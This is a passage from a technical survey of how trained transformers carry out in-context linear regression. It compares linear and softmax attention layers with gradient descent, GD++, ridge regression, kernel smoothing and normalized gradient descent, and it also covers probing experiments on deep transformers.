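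Models with separate weights in each layer are harder to match to GD++. A five-layer model reached a loss close to zero, and its behaviour agreed almost perfectly with GD++ when each GD++ step had its own $\eta$ and $\gamma$ (ten numbers in all). It also did better than the ten-layer model with shared weights. The table above suggests that this is because a $\gamma$ that suits the original data is too small for data that is already better conditioned, so repeating it brings little further improvement. But averaging the five-layer model's weights with those of GD++ usually raised the loss and worked only for some seeds.

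This failure does not show that the five-layer model runs a different algorithm. The averaging test corrects each layer for one kind of rescaling, in which one matrix product grows and the other shrinks. When layers have separate weights, changes in one layer can also offset changes in another. For instance, if one layer shrinks the inputs more, the next can use larger weights. Two networks could therefore make the same predictions even though averaging their weights produces a network that predicts badly. The failure does remove the best evidence for a match. For the five-layer model, von Oswald and colleagues have only similar behaviour as evidence, which proves less here than it did for one layer, because a model with almost no error has to agree with any other accurate method.

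Unfamiliar data provides a better test. Von Oswald and colleagues rescaled the inputs and the true weights, and also drew inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions. The two-layer model with shared weights stayed almost identical to GD++ throughout, while the five-layer model drifted away from it far outside the training range. The five-layer model's remaining agreement with GD++ may partly reflect clipping. For models deeper than two layers, they clipped all token values to between −10 and 10 in both the network and GD++. This kept training stable, but it also caps both losses at a similar level when the data gets extreme.

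They found a similar resemblance in a 12-layer model with four attention heads and feed-forward networks, again from behaviour alone.

### What the theory of deeper stacks proves

Theorists found the best weights for one layer and proved that training reaches them. Ahn and colleagues have weaker results for several layers, obtained by restricting the weights. In layer $\ell$, a matrix $A_\ell$ compares the inputs, a matrix $B_\ell$ changes them, and all the weights that would mix inputs with labels are zero. If every $B_\ell$ is also zero, each layer performs exactly one step of gradient descent, with $A_\ell$ as the preconditioner.

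They take inputs with covariance $\Sigma$ and true weights with covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$. Under these assumptions, stretching the inputs only changes the problem's coordinates. They show that when $B_\ell=0$, the loss has critical points (where its gradient is zero) of the form $A_\ell=a_\ell\Sigma^{-1}$, with one number $a_\ell$ per layer. At these points, the layers perform gradient descent preconditioned by the inverse covariance of the training inputs. When $B_\ell$ is free, there are critical points with $A_\ell=a_\ell\Sigma^{-1}$ and $B_\ell=b_\ell I$. When $\Sigma=I$, these are exactly GD++.

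A critical point is a place where training would stay if it started there. It may be a minimum, but it may also be a saddle point that training leaves at the slightest disturbance, like the all-zero weights of a single layer. Ahn and colleagues prove that the loss can have several critical points, and they don't show that the others correspond to similar algorithms. The theorem shows that weights of this form can make the gradient arbitrarily small, but not that any of them make it exactly zero, so they may not include a critical point. The proof starts from weights of this form and follows a path that keeps the form while lowering the loss at least as fast as gradient flow would. Since the loss cannot fall below zero, the gradient must eventually become tiny somewhere along the path. Actual training starts from random weights, and the theorem doesn't establish where it leads.

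The paper proves a global result only for two layers with $B_\ell=0$, symmetric $A_\ell$ and standard Gaussian data. In that setting, some global minimum has diagonal $A_\ell$, so it implements gradient descent with a separate step size for each coordinate.

Ahn and colleagues trained three-layer stacks from random Gaussian weights on five-dimensional inputs whose variance in one direction was a sixteenth of the largest. In five runs, each with a different $\Sigma$, the loss fell to nearly zero, the $A_\ell$ approached multiples of $\Sigma^{-1}$, and the $B_\ell$ approached multiples of the identity. The step sizes also grew from the first layer to the last, as expected from GD++, because later layers receive better-conditioned inputs. This is good evidence that training reaches the points in the theorem, though only in networks whose weights they had already restricted to that family.

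### Prompts with different amounts of noise

GD++ has no way to adjust to noisy labels. The best ridge penalty depends on the noise level, so when the noise level varies between prompts, a good algorithm has to estimate it from the examples. In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) trained linear attention on this harder problem.

They first prove that if attention ignores the query token, then after every layer the query's label entry equals $-w^\top x_{\text{query}}$ for some implicit weight vector $w$ that depends on the examples. This holds for any network weights, even random ones, so the existence of $w$ in every layer is not evidence that a network has learned a regression algorithm. The evidence has to come from how $w$ changes between layers.

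With weights restricted to multiples of the identity on the inputs, a layer is described by just four numbers, one for each way in which inputs and labels can affect each other. GD++ uses two of them, for the gradient step and the change to the inputs. The other two allow the following:

- The layer can rescale all the label entries by a factor that depends on the sum of squared labels. Noisier labels are larger on average, so a negative coefficient shrinks the prediction more when there is more noise. Ridge regression does much the same. With many standard Gaussian examples, it multiplies the least-squares answer by about $n/(n+\sigma^2)$.
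- The layer can add label information to the inputs. In a simplified two-layer case, this multiplies the next step size by $1+\omega\sum_i r_i^2$, where the $r_i$ are the errors left by least squares. If $\omega$ is negative, noisy prompts get smaller steps, which resembles stopping gradient descent early.

The changes to $w$ also depend on a second vector that carries gradients over from earlier layers. Vladymyrov and colleagues compare this to momentum, which continues partly in the direction of previous steps. The comparison is loose because the update uses matrices where momentum uses two constants.

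In the experiments, each prompt had 20 examples in 10 dimensions and its own noise level $\sigma$, usually drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum set no higher than 7. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained single-head stacks of one to seven layers with full matrices, diagonal matrices, or only the two numbers of GD++, and reported the best of five seeds. They measured how much each model's error exceeded that of ridge regression with the true noise level.

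GD++ did about as well as ridge regression with one fixed penalty for all prompts. With three or more layers, the full and diagonal models did much better. With four layers, they beat ridge regression that estimated the noise from least-squares residuals when the maximum $\sigma$ was at least 4. With five or more, they matched or beat a version of that method with two extra parameters tuned to the problem. An iterative version without matrix inversion needed about 100 gradient steps to match the performance of the ordinary noise-estimating method.

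The full and diagonal models had similar losses but probably implemented different algorithms. When $\sigma$ was only 1 or 3 in training, the full model was more accurate at those two values, and the diagonal model was more accurate at values not used in training.

The diagonal model differs from GD++ only in its two extra numbers, so the comparison shows that they matter. Their role in a trained network is less clear, because the accounts of rescaling and smaller steps come from simplified cases in which most of the other terms are zero, while trained layers use all four at once. The experiment does show that training produces GD++ when GD++ suits the data, and goes beyond it when the noise varies.

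### An update rule read from trained weights

The averaging test had failed when layers had separate weights, but Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, read the algorithm directly from such a stack. They trained linear attention to fill in the missing corner of a matrix. This task is regression when the visible blocks are the example inputs $A$ (one column each), their labels $B$ and a query $q$. Most of their matrices had 18 examples in 18 dimensions with two queries and two labels per example, a rank of 10, and a condition number of around 1,000.

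They simplified the trained weights step by step, checking the error as they went. Removing seven of eight heads made little difference. They then set small entries to zero and grouped the remaining ones into a few distinct values, which left nearly diagonal matrices with only three numbers per layer. For a single query and a single label, with $p$ as the slot for the answer, the resulting layer is

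$$\begin{aligned}A&\leftarrow A-\gamma\rho\,AA^\top A, & B&\leftarrow B-\gamma\rho\,BA^\top A,\\ q&\leftarrow q-\eta\rho\,AA^\top q, & p&\leftarrow p-\eta\rho\,BA^\top q,\end{aligned}$$

with $\rho=1/\|A\|^2$, where $\|A\|$ is the largest singular value of $A$. The trained networks had $\gamma\approx1$ and $\eta\approx1.9$. (Lutz and colleagues use the two letters the other way round.) They call the rule EAGLE, for Emergent Algorithm for Global Low-rank Estimation.

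The rule moves the answer from $q$ to $p$. For the earlier examples (1, 2), (2, 4) and (−1, −2), with the query 3 and $\eta\rho=0.1$, we have $AA^\top=6$ and $BA^\top=12$, so one layer takes $q$ from 3 to 1.2 and $p$ from 0 to −3.6. The answer so far is $-p=3.6$, and the remaining query of 1.2 accounts for another $2\times1.2=2.4$, giving the correct total of 6. Every layer preserves this total, so $-p$ is the full answer once $q$ reaches zero. The first line also evens out the eigenvalues of $AA^\top$, exactly as in GD++.

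Lutz and colleagues note that with one label and one query, this is the GD++ update. Each of their tokens holds one coordinate of all the examples, whereas von Oswald and colleagues use one token per example. So the query shrinks here, while in GD++ the examples' labels shrink to residuals, but the predictions are the same when the constants are equal.

The mean squared difference between the network's hidden states and those of the extracted rule, averaged over ten seeds, stayed below 0.0006 at every layer. Replacing the layers' separate constants with the shared ones changed the predictions by a mean squared difference of 0.00035, while the network's own error was about 0.001. The match is close but doesn't rule out smaller corrections. Networks whose attention was limited to five dimensions, or whose heads each saw only one part of the data, learned variants of the same rule.

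The extracted rule is somewhat better than the network it came from because it recomputes $\|A\|$ for every prompt. The network's weights are fixed, and training set them to suit the largest $\|A\|$ that normally occurs in a batch. Lutz and colleagues attribute occasional spikes in the training loss to matrices with an unusually large $\|A\|$, on which the learned method failed to converge. They prove fast convergence for the rule with the recomputed norm and constants of 1/3 and 1, not for the trained values.

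They also reject the name "gradient descent", for two reasons. The first is that the network only transforms data and never holds a weight vector. This objection is largely about how to describe the network, since Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that such a vector exists at every layer. The second is that conditioning happens throughout the layers and is central to the method, which makes it closer to Newton–Schulz iteration than to ordinary gradient steps.

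### Division in very small networks

All these networks build up an inverse from products and sums. Layer normalization is a shortcut because it divides by a standard deviation. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, used this division to construct a two-layer network that computes the least-squares line for one input and an intercept. The first layer subtracts the means. In the second, attention produces four numbers of the form $(V,\,e,\,-e,\,-V)$, where $V$ is the variance of the inputs and $e$ is a very small multiple of the covariance $C$ times the centred input. Their standard deviation is almost exactly $V/\sqrt2$, so normalization turns $e$ into $\sqrt2\,e/V$, which contains the slope of the line, $C/V$, as a factor.

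This construction is only approximate because the averages include the query. A later paper by Hagiwara removes this error with a mask. In both papers, Hagiwara trained ten networks of this size on prompts with 50 noisy examples, using the least-squares prediction as the target.

The best masked network had a mean squared error of 0.000058. Gradient descent could not reach this error in two layers. Even with perfectly centred data and the best possible step sizes, its error on these inputs would be about 0.04 after one step, 0.003 after two, 0.0003 after three and 0.00005 after four. This rules out plain gradient descent but not a method like GD++, which reaches higher powers in the same number of layers.

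The evidence for division comes from inside the networks. If a network divides as in the construction, $1/V$ should correlate with the reciprocal of the standard deviation in its second normalization, and in the best masked run the correlation was 0.97. That network still put its answer together differently from the construction. The query's position supplied the slope, and the other 50 positions helped correct the intercept.

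Only two of the ten masked runs and two of the ten unmasked runs had a correlation above 0.9. A high correlation was not necessary for accuracy. Two masked networks with correlations below 0.5 were more accurate than the one with the highest correlation, 0.99, and the most accurate unmasked network had a correlation of only 0.51. Hagiwara concludes that networks of this size probably have more than one way to find the line.

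The placement of normalization also matters. Hagiwara applies it to the output of attention, where it can divide one computed quantity by another. Von Oswald and colleagues placed it before attention, as most transformers do, and their one- and two-layer models did worse than the same number of gradient descent steps on data like that seen in training. They suggest that normalizing the tokens before attention discards information about the inputs and labels. But on inputs much larger than those in training, the normalized models did better than gradient descent.

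## One layer of softmax attention

The results so far concern linear attention. Standard transformers use softmax attention, where the output of a single head differs from the gradient step by a constant offset. A second head can remove that offset.

### The offset and its cancellation

Consider a head that gives example $i$ the score $\omega\,x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}$ and outputs $\mu$ times the resulting weighted average of the labels. Training sets the two numbers $\omega$ and $\mu$. When the scores are small, $e^s\approx 1+s$, and the output is approximately

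$$\mu\,\bar y+\frac{\mu\omega}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i-\bar x)^\top x_{\text{query}} .$$

The first term is the offset, a multiple of the mean label that does not depend on the query. The second term is a gradient step from zero with step size $\mu\omega$, except that the softmax's normalization subtracts the mean $\bar x$ from the inputs. A smaller $\omega$ improves the approximation but increases the offset, because $\mu$ must grow to keep the step size the same.

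A second head with $-\omega$ and $-\mu$ has offset $-\mu\bar y$, which cancels the first head's offset. Its gradient term has the same sign as the first head's, since $(-\mu)(-\omega)=\mu\omega$, so the pair takes a step of size $2\mu\omega$. The second-order terms of the exponential also cancel.

For the earlier examples (1, 2), (2, 4) and (−1, −2) with the query 3, a head with $\omega=0.1$ averages the labels to 2.17, and a head with $\omega=-0.1$ averages them to 0.37. For a step size of 0.4, a single head needs $\mu=4$ and returns 8.7, of which 5.3 is offset. Two heads with $\mu=\pm2$ return $2\times(2.17-0.37)=3.6$, close to the 3.7 of a gradient step with centred inputs. The plain gradient step gives 4.8, which differs because these three inputs have a mean of 0.67. This gap shrinks when a prompt has many examples drawn from a distribution centred on zero.

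Von Oswald and colleagues proposed a simpler form of this correction, without the centring, to explain their experiments. One trained softmax head could not match the loss of a gradient step, and tuning the learning rate and starting weights made no real difference. Adding a second head closed most of the gap and brought the layer's implicit weight vectors much closer to those of gradient descent, though not as close as linear attention did.

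They then multiplied each head's key–query matrix by the weight it puts on the labels. The off-diagonal entries of the two resulting matrices were almost equal and opposite, so the sum of the matrices was nearly diagonal, as a gradient step requires. This shows that the heads correct each other, but it is less direct evidence about the offset, which cancels only if the two label weights sum to zero.

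Layer normalization, the other standard component missing from the linear models, also weakens the match with gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues tested it with linear attention in a single-layer model and in a two-layer model with normalization only between the layers. The single-layer model agreed clearly less with gradient descent than it had without normalization, while the two-layer model still agreed fairly well. Extra heads helped little in either case.

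Part of the reason, in the single layer, is that normalization turns the query tokens $(x_{\text{query}},0)$ and $(2x_{\text{query}},0)$ into the same vector, although the right answer doubles. This insensitivity to scale would also explain why the normalized layer did better than gradient descent on very large inputs. If all inputs grow by a factor $c$, the prediction of a fixed gradient step grows by $c^3$, while the normalized layer's prediction does not change.

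### Trained heads form opposite pairs

He, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured the label weights directly in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*. They trained single softmax layers with different numbers of heads, starting from ordinary random weights, on prompts with 40 examples in 5 dimensions and label noise of variance 0.1. In every head, the part of the key–query matrix that compares inputs became a multiple $\omega$ of the identity, and the output came to depend only on the labels, with weight $\mu$. The two numbers $\omega$ and $\mu$ therefore describe each head, as in the derivation above.

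With two heads, $\omega$ settled near 0.13 and −0.13, and $\mu$ near 3.5 and −3.5, so the offsets cancel. A trained layer with four heads had one positive head, two negative heads whose label weights together offset the positive head's, and a fourth head with weights close to zero. This layer made nearly the same predictions as the two-head layer. The 12-layer model of Garg and colleagues has eight heads in every layer, enough for several such pairs.

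The trained pair's step size is $2\times0.1267\times3.5006=0.887$. The best step size in the analysis by He and colleagues is $1/(1+(1+\sigma^2)d/n)$, which equals 0.879 here. They also replaced the exponential in the softmax with other functions that are roughly linear near zero, such as $1+\tanh(s)$. $\omega$ and $\mu$ changed a lot, but the step size stayed between 0.88 and 1.01. This is strong evidence that the layer's behaviour depends on the linear part of the exponential.

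In their account of training, the label weights first come to sum to zero, and $\omega$ and $\mu$ take the same sign in each head. Later $\omega$ shrinks and $\mu$ grows, but their product changes little. The ideal end point is $\omega\to0$, where the pair takes an exact gradient step on centred inputs. Training stops before reaching this point because the loss is nearly flat in that direction, and where it stops depends on details such as the learning rate. These results come from an approximation to the loss that is accurate for long prompts and small weights.

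Since $\omega$ does not reach zero, the gradient-descent description holds only for inputs at about the training scale. With $\omega=0.13$ in 5 dimensions, a typical score has a magnitude of about 0.28, small enough for the first-order expansion to be accurate. Doubling all the inputs would quadruple the scores to about 1.1, where the expansion is poor.

When the inputs were correlated, the two key–query matrices became $\gamma\Omega$ and $-\gamma\Omega$, where $\gamma$ is a small number and $\Omega$ acts as a preconditioner. He and colleagues conjecture that $\Omega$ is the inverse of the matrix $\Gamma$ found for linear attention, with an added term for label noise. The trained weights were closer to this matrix than to the inverse covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$. Like a linear layer, a softmax layer therefore uses one preconditioner for all prompts, so it should have similar trouble when the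 covariance changes.

Softmax attention handles a change in the number of examples better than linear attention does. He et al. trained both kinds of layer on 40 examples and tested them on 10 to 100. The softmax layers' error kept falling as the prompts got longer, while the linear layer's error began to rise after 40 examples. Softmax divides by the total weight of all the examples in the prompt, but the linear layer kept the factor 1/40 from training, so its sum became too large on longer prompts. Dividing by the actual number of examples would fix this without softmax.

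The paper describes the error of multi-head attention as comparable to that of optimally tuned ridge regression, up to a constant factor. This comparison makes the gap look smaller because both errors include the noise in the query's own label, which no method can predict. At these settings, the noise contributes 0.1 to each error. According to the paper's approximation, the best gradient step adds another 0.12, while ridge regression adds about 0.015.

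### Kernel smoothing

A single softmax head can instead be described as kernel smoothing, the averaging of nearby labels. If all inputs have the same length, $e^{\omega x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}}$ is proportional to $e^{-\omega\|x_i-x_{\text{query}}\|^2/2}$, a bell curve of width $1/\sqrt\omega$ around the query. A head with positive $\omega$ is then the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a standard kernel smoother, with its output multiplied by $\mu$.

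The two descriptions overlap, since a gradient step from zero also weights labels by similarity to the query. Von Oswald and colleagues think the smoothing view applies only to a single layer, because deeper layers work on labels that earlier layers have already changed. Within one layer, the important difference is that a gradient step's prediction is linear in the query, while a smoother's is nonlinear and can never exceed $\mu$ times the largest label.

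Which of the two training produces depends first on the number of heads. In the experiment with 5 dimensions, a single head reached $\omega\approx0.52$ and $\mu\approx1.42$. Its scores were thus four times as large as those of a two-head layer, too large for the linear approximation. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, had already worked out why. For long prompts, the loss of a single head is approximately

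$$1+\sigma^2-2\mu\omega+\mu^2\Bigl(\omega^2+\frac{1+\sigma^2}{n}\,e^{d\omega^2}\Bigr).$$

The term with the exponential is the error from averaging a limited number of labels. When $\omega$ is near zero, it is about $\mu^2(1+\sigma^2)/n$, the average squared size of the offset. When $\omega$ is large, it becomes very large because a few examples receive nearly all the weight. With the best $\mu$ for each $\omega$, the loss is lowest where $e^{d\omega^2}/\omega^2$ is lowest, at $\omega=1/\sqrt d$, regardless of the noise level or the number of examples. In 5 dimensions that is 0.45, fairly close to the trained value.

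A single head smooths because the offset causes too much error when scores are small. Two heads cancel the offset, so they can use small scores. Under the same approximation, for long prompts, the error of the best single head, excluding label noise, is $e\approx2.7$ times that of the best pair.

In *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Linear Regression*, Cui, Ren and colleagues (2024) also found that both errors fall in proportion to $1/n$, with a smaller constant for two heads. They attribute the advantage to the signs of the weights. For a linear function through zero, an example at $-x$ is as informative about the label at $x$ as an example at $x$, if the sign of its label is flipped. One softmax head can give the example at $-x$ only a small positive weight, but subtracting a second head can make that weight negative.

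A layer with several heads can learn a separate kernel smoother for each label instead of a gradient step. Chen and colleagues studied Gaussian inputs with several labels per example, where each label depends on its own group of coordinates. They prove that under gradient flow each head specializes in one label. At first the loss barely moves, while the head with the largest starting weight for a label slowly widens its lead over the other heads. The loss then drops suddenly as that head takes over the label, and the weights converge, with $\omega=1/\sqrt{d_i}$ for a label that depends on $d_i$ coordinates.

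This result depends on starting the keys and queries equal. They then remain equal, which makes each $\omega$ a square, so no head can become negative and form an opposite pair. He and colleagues used random starting weights, which allow negative heads, and two labels that shared some of their coordinates. With at least four heads, each label got its own group containing a positive and a negative head. Each group took a gradient step using only its label's coordinates. With three heads, one run produced a head that was positive for one label and negative for the other. With two heads, the pair took a single preconditioned step for both labels.

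What the layer learns also depends on the inputs. *In-Context Convergence of Transformers* (Huang, Cheng and Liang, 2023) studies a layer with one head and $\mu$ fixed at 1, where every input is one of $K$ unit vectors at right angles to each other and the labels have no noise. It proves that training by gradient descent from zero makes the head attend almost entirely to examples whose input is identical to the query. The prediction is then the average of their labels, all of which equal the right answer. This is a lookup, which is what kernel smoothing becomes in the limit of a very narrow kernel.

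A gradient step would do worse on these data. If the query's vector makes up a share $q$ of the examples, one step of size $\eta$ from zero predicts $\eta q$ times the right answer. With a step size of $K$, the prediction is right when the vector appears exactly as often as expected, but it is double the right answer when the vector appears twice as often. Softmax divides by the actual count, so it avoids this error. Huang and colleagues also study the case where one vector is far more common than the rest. During training, the model learns to look up the common vector first and the rare ones later, and the error ends up close to zero for all the vectors.

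### Normalized gradient descent in classification

Softmax's division is an obstacle for a squared-error loss, but there is a loss for which it produces an exact step of a gradient method. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, study classification, where each label is +1 or −1 and the network outputs a weight vector $\theta$ instead of a prediction for a query. Writing $z_i=y_ix_i$, they use the exponential loss

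$$L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i e^{-\theta^\top z_i}.$$

(Logistic regression usually means a slightly different loss, but theorists often treat the two together.) Dividing the negative gradient by the loss gives

$$-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)}=\sum_i\frac{e^{-\theta^\top z_i}}{\sum_r e^{-\theta^\top z_r}}\,z_i .$$

The right-hand side is the output of one softmax head in which $\theta$ provides the query and the $z_i$ provide the keys and values. The head therefore takes an exact step of normalized gradient descent, which divides the gradient by the current loss. This doesn't require a second head or small attention scores.

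Zhang and Cao then trained such a layer to imitate a teacher that takes one step of ordinary gradient descent, $\theta_0-\alpha\nabla L(\theta_0)$, from a random unit vector $\theta_0$. When training starts from zero weights, only two numbers change, $C_1$, which multiplies the head's output, and $C_2$, which multiplies its scores. They prove that with enough examples these converge to approximately $\alpha e^{\sigma^2/2}$ and 1, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the inputs. With these values, the layer performs normalized gradient descent rather than the ordinary gradient descent its teacher used. In simulations with 20 to 30 dimensions, the trained weights approached these values.

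Softmax always divides by the sum of the exponentials, so a layer of this form cannot take an ordinary gradient step on every prompt, however long it trains. This is a simpler explanation than Zhang and Cao's suggestion that transformers may discover algorithms different from the one that supervises them. The factor $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ is roughly the loss at a random $\theta_0$, so $C_1$ restores the average amount that the softmax divides out. In high dimensions and with many examples, that loss is nearly the same for every prompt, so the layer's step is almost the same as an ordinary gradient step on the training data.

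The difference appears when the layer runs repeatedly, because ordinary gradient steps become very small as $\theta$ improves and the loss falls, while normalized steps do not. When Zhang and Cao applied the trained layer many times to inputs from new distributions, it stayed close to normalized gradient descent and came nearer to the true direction than ordinary gradient descent did in the same number of steps.

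## Deep transformers compared with ridge regression and probed for weights

Standard deep transformers have softmax attention, a feed-forward network and layer normalization in every layer, so their weights are much harder to interpret than those of linear attention. In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues studied these transformers by comparing their answers with those of textbook methods and searching their hidden states for quantities that those methods compute. The deepest networks gave answers close to those of least squares and ridge regression, and much further from those of a single step of gradient descent.

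The models were decoder transformers, the causally masked type that includes GPT-2. They had 16 layers, a hidden size of 512 and 4 heads, the combination with the lowest validation loss in a search over those three settings. Training took 500,000 iterations on prompts of 40 pairs with 8-dimensional inputs. The inputs and the true weights came from standard Gaussian distributions.

### Agreement with least squares and ridge regression

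The first measure is the squared prediction difference (SPD). Two methods $A_1$ and $A_2$ receive the same examples $D$ and predict the label of the same new input $x'$, and the measure is the average squared gap between their predictions:

$$\mathrm{SPD}(A_1,A_2)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(A_1(D)(x')-A_2(D)(x'))^2\bigr].$$

The second is the implicit linear weight difference (ILWD), which compares weight vectors. A transformer doesn't output a weight vector, so Akyürek and colleagues give it one set of examples, record its predictions $\hat y_i$ on many new inputs $x'_i$, and fit a linear model to them:

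$$\hat w_A=\arg\min_w\sum_i(\hat y_i-w^\top x_i')^2,\qquad \mathrm{ILWD}(A_1,A_2)=\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat w_{A_1}-\hat w_{A_2}\|^2 .$$

They divide both measures by the input dimension. On this scale, a method that always predicts zero has an SPD of 1 from the truth.

On noiseless data, the network's predictions differed from those of ordinary least squares by less than 0.01 for almost any number of examples. One step of gradient descent on all the examples, one pass of gradient descent through them one at a time, and ridge regression with a nonzero penalty all matched the network less closely. Averaging the labels of the three nearest inputs was an especially poor match. This averaging is close to kernel smoothing, so the deep network does not behave like the single softmax head that smooths labels.

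With fewer than 8 examples, the network's predictions followed the shortest weight vector that fits the data, as least squares does. In a two-dimensional problem with one example, the input (1, 1) with label 2, the weight vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all fit, but they predict 2, −2 and 0 for the query (1, −1). The shortest, (1, 1), is also the best guess when the true weights come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, because the example carries no information about the difference between the two weights, and positive and negative differences are equally likely. Gradient descent from zero would also end at (1, 1), since every step adds a multiple of the input. The match with the shortest solution is therefore consistent with every candidate algorithm.

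Every candidate algorithm makes predictions that are linear in the query, but the network's predictions are only approximately linear when it has few examples. When Akyürek and colleagues measured how well a linear model fits the network's predictions, the fit was imperfect with few examples and improved as the number approached 8. The weight difference doesn't capture this, because it compares each method only with the linear model closest to the network. With few examples, the network therefore computes something slightly different from any of the textbook algorithms, though its predictions stay close to theirs.

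Akyürek and colleagues next added Gaussian noise to the labels. They varied the noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the variance $\tau^2$ of the true weights, whose ratio $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ is the optimal ridge penalty. Given a single example with input 1 and label 2, least squares gives a weight of 2, but if the two variances are equal, the optimal penalty is 1 and the best estimate is $2/(1+1)=1$. They compared the network with ridge regression at several penalties, using prompts with fewer examples than dimensions, where the penalty matters most. At every noise level they tried, the network most closely matched ridge regression with the optimal penalty.

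A match with the optimal predictor is weak evidence about which method the network uses, and the choice of alternatives here makes it weaker. Both gradient descent baselines ran for very few steps, whereas a 16-layer network could take 16. With 40 examples in 8 dimensions, 16 well-chosen steps of plain gradient descent would differ from least squares by less than 0.001 on the same scale, so the observed agreement cannot rule them out. Near 8 examples, the smallest eigenvalue is often close to zero, and the difference after 16 steps would still be more than 0.1. If the network also matches least squares there, that is evidence against one plain gradient step per layer, but not against GD++ or Newton iteration.

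Later papers sometimes cite this work as evidence that transformers use gradient descent. In July 2026, Hagiwara listed it among studies finding that the solver in a transformer is "basically the gradient descent algorithm". That description fits one of the work's hand-set constructions, but the work did not show that its trained network uses gradient descent.

### Fewer layers and smaller hidden states

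The main network is large enough that its size hardly limits its accuracy. Smaller networks are more informative, because they cannot reach the optimal answer and their errors depend on what they compute. Akyürek and colleagues varied the depth of the network, choosing the best hidden size and number of heads at each depth. They tested the networks on noiseless problems, again using prompts with too few examples to determine the weights.

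| Layers | Closest reference method |
|---|---|
| 1 | One step of gradient descent, though the fit is poor in absolute terms |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Ordinary least squares |

The one-layer result agrees with the later findings for single layers of softmax attention. The fit may be poor because these one-layer networks also have a feed-forward part and layer normalization, and they receive $x_i$ and $y_i$ as separate tokens, so a single layer has to do more before it can compare examples.

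Akyürek and colleagues call the changes between these regimes algorithmic phase transitions. This term is stronger than the evidence supports, especially for the ridge regime. The experiment has no noise, so a ridge penalty only adds error, and nothing in the training objective favours it. But any iterative method that stops early resembles ridge regression, because both recover the weights well in directions with large eigenvalues and poorly in directions with small ones. Three gradient steps of size 0.5, for example, recover 14% of the true weight in a direction with eigenvalue 0.1 and 88% in one with eigenvalue 1. Ridge regression with a penalty of $0.3n$ recovers 25% and 77%, while least squares recovers 100% in both directions. A network that took three such steps would therefore look closest to ridge regression, unless three steps of gradient descent were also among the algorithms compared.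 The three regimes could all come from one iterative method that converges further with more layers.

Hidden size had a similar effect. Networks came close to ridge regression once the hidden size reached 16 for 8-dimensional problems and 32 for 16-dimensional ones. The ridge construction of Akyürek and colleagues stores a $d\times d$ matrix in the hidden state of a single token. Even a symmetric 8 × 8 matrix has 36 independent entries, too many for a hidden state of size 16. The trained networks must therefore spread the matrix over several tokens or use a method, such as gradient descent, that never stores it.

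They also asked how large a network must be to fit least squares better than ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1. A single attention head was enough for every input dimension they tried, from 1 to 20, so deeper networks do not need a second head in each layer to cancel the offset of softmax attention.

### Decoding the moment vector and the weights

To find out how the network arrives at its answers, Akyürek and colleagues trained probes, small models that predict a chosen quantity from the network's hidden states. Using problems with 4-dimensional inputs, they probed for the moment vector $X^\top y$ (the sum of the example inputs, each multiplied by its label) and the least-squares weight vector for the examples seen so far.

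They froze the trained transformer, took the hidden states $h_t$ of one layer at all positions $t$, and computed

$$\hat v=F\Bigl(\sum_t\alpha_t\,W h_t\Bigr),\qquad \alpha=\operatorname{softmax}(s).$$

The probe learns the scores $s$, the matrix $W$ and the function $F$, and outputs $\hat v$, an estimate of the target. The scores are the same for every prompt, so the weights $\alpha_t$ show which positions the probe uses. $F$ is either a linear map or a neural network with one hidden layer of 512 units. The target is encoded linearly if the linear map can recover it, and nonlinearly if only the network can. Akyürek and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of target, layer and number of examples.

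Neither target was readable from the input layer, but the moment vector became readable around layer 7 and the weight vector around layer 12. The probes read both mainly from the position of the latest label, $y_n$. Once there were at least as many examples as dimensions, they used all later label positions about equally. Nonlinear probes did better than linear ones for both targets, whereas the constructions of Akyürek and colleagues store both linearly.

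A probe with 512 hidden units might do some of the computation itself. To check this, the researchers trained a second transformer on problems where the true weight vector was always (1, 1, 1, 1), so it could ignore the examples and just add up the entries of the query. They then gave it prompts with random weight vectors and trained the same kind of probe on its hidden states. The errors were clearly higher than for the original network, so the original results depend on something the network does when it has to learn from examples.

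The design of the probe also supports this. The probe averages the hidden states before applying $F$, and each $x_i$ and $y_i$ is a separate input token, so the probe cannot multiply each input by its own label. The transformer must do this for the moment vector to be readable. The evidence for the weight vector is weaker. The weights can be computed from the moment vector and the ten distinct entries of $X^\top X$, so if a layer held those, a nonlinear probe could do part of the matrix inversion. The control does not rule this out, because a network that ignores the examples would not need to compute those entries either.

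Gradient descent, Newton iteration and the ridge formula all use the moment vector and end at or near the least-squares weights, so the order in which the two targets appear does not identify the algorithm. Probing for the intermediate weight vectors of gradient descent or the successive inverse estimates of Newton iteration would be more specific. Fu and colleagues come closer to this by retraining a readout at every layer and comparing its predictions with those of both methods.

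The location of the weights is somewhat more informative. In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, each example's token holds only its own input and residual, and no token holds the weight vector. A probe reads the weights mainly from the latest label, which suggests that this deep network collects them in one place. That would be evidence against von Oswald and colleagues' layout for gradient descent, but not against gradient descent itself, because the construction of Akyürek and colleagues writes the weights into a hidden state.

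### Changing the encoded weight

A quantity can be readable from a hidden state without affecting the output. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, tested this on the simplest regression problem, $y=wx$ with scalar $w$. They trained 25 transformers with one to five layers and hidden sizes from 2 to 32, each with one attention head and no layer normalization. The smaller models often had no readable trace of $w$. The larger ones usually encoded $w$ linearly, and some encoded mainly $w^2$.

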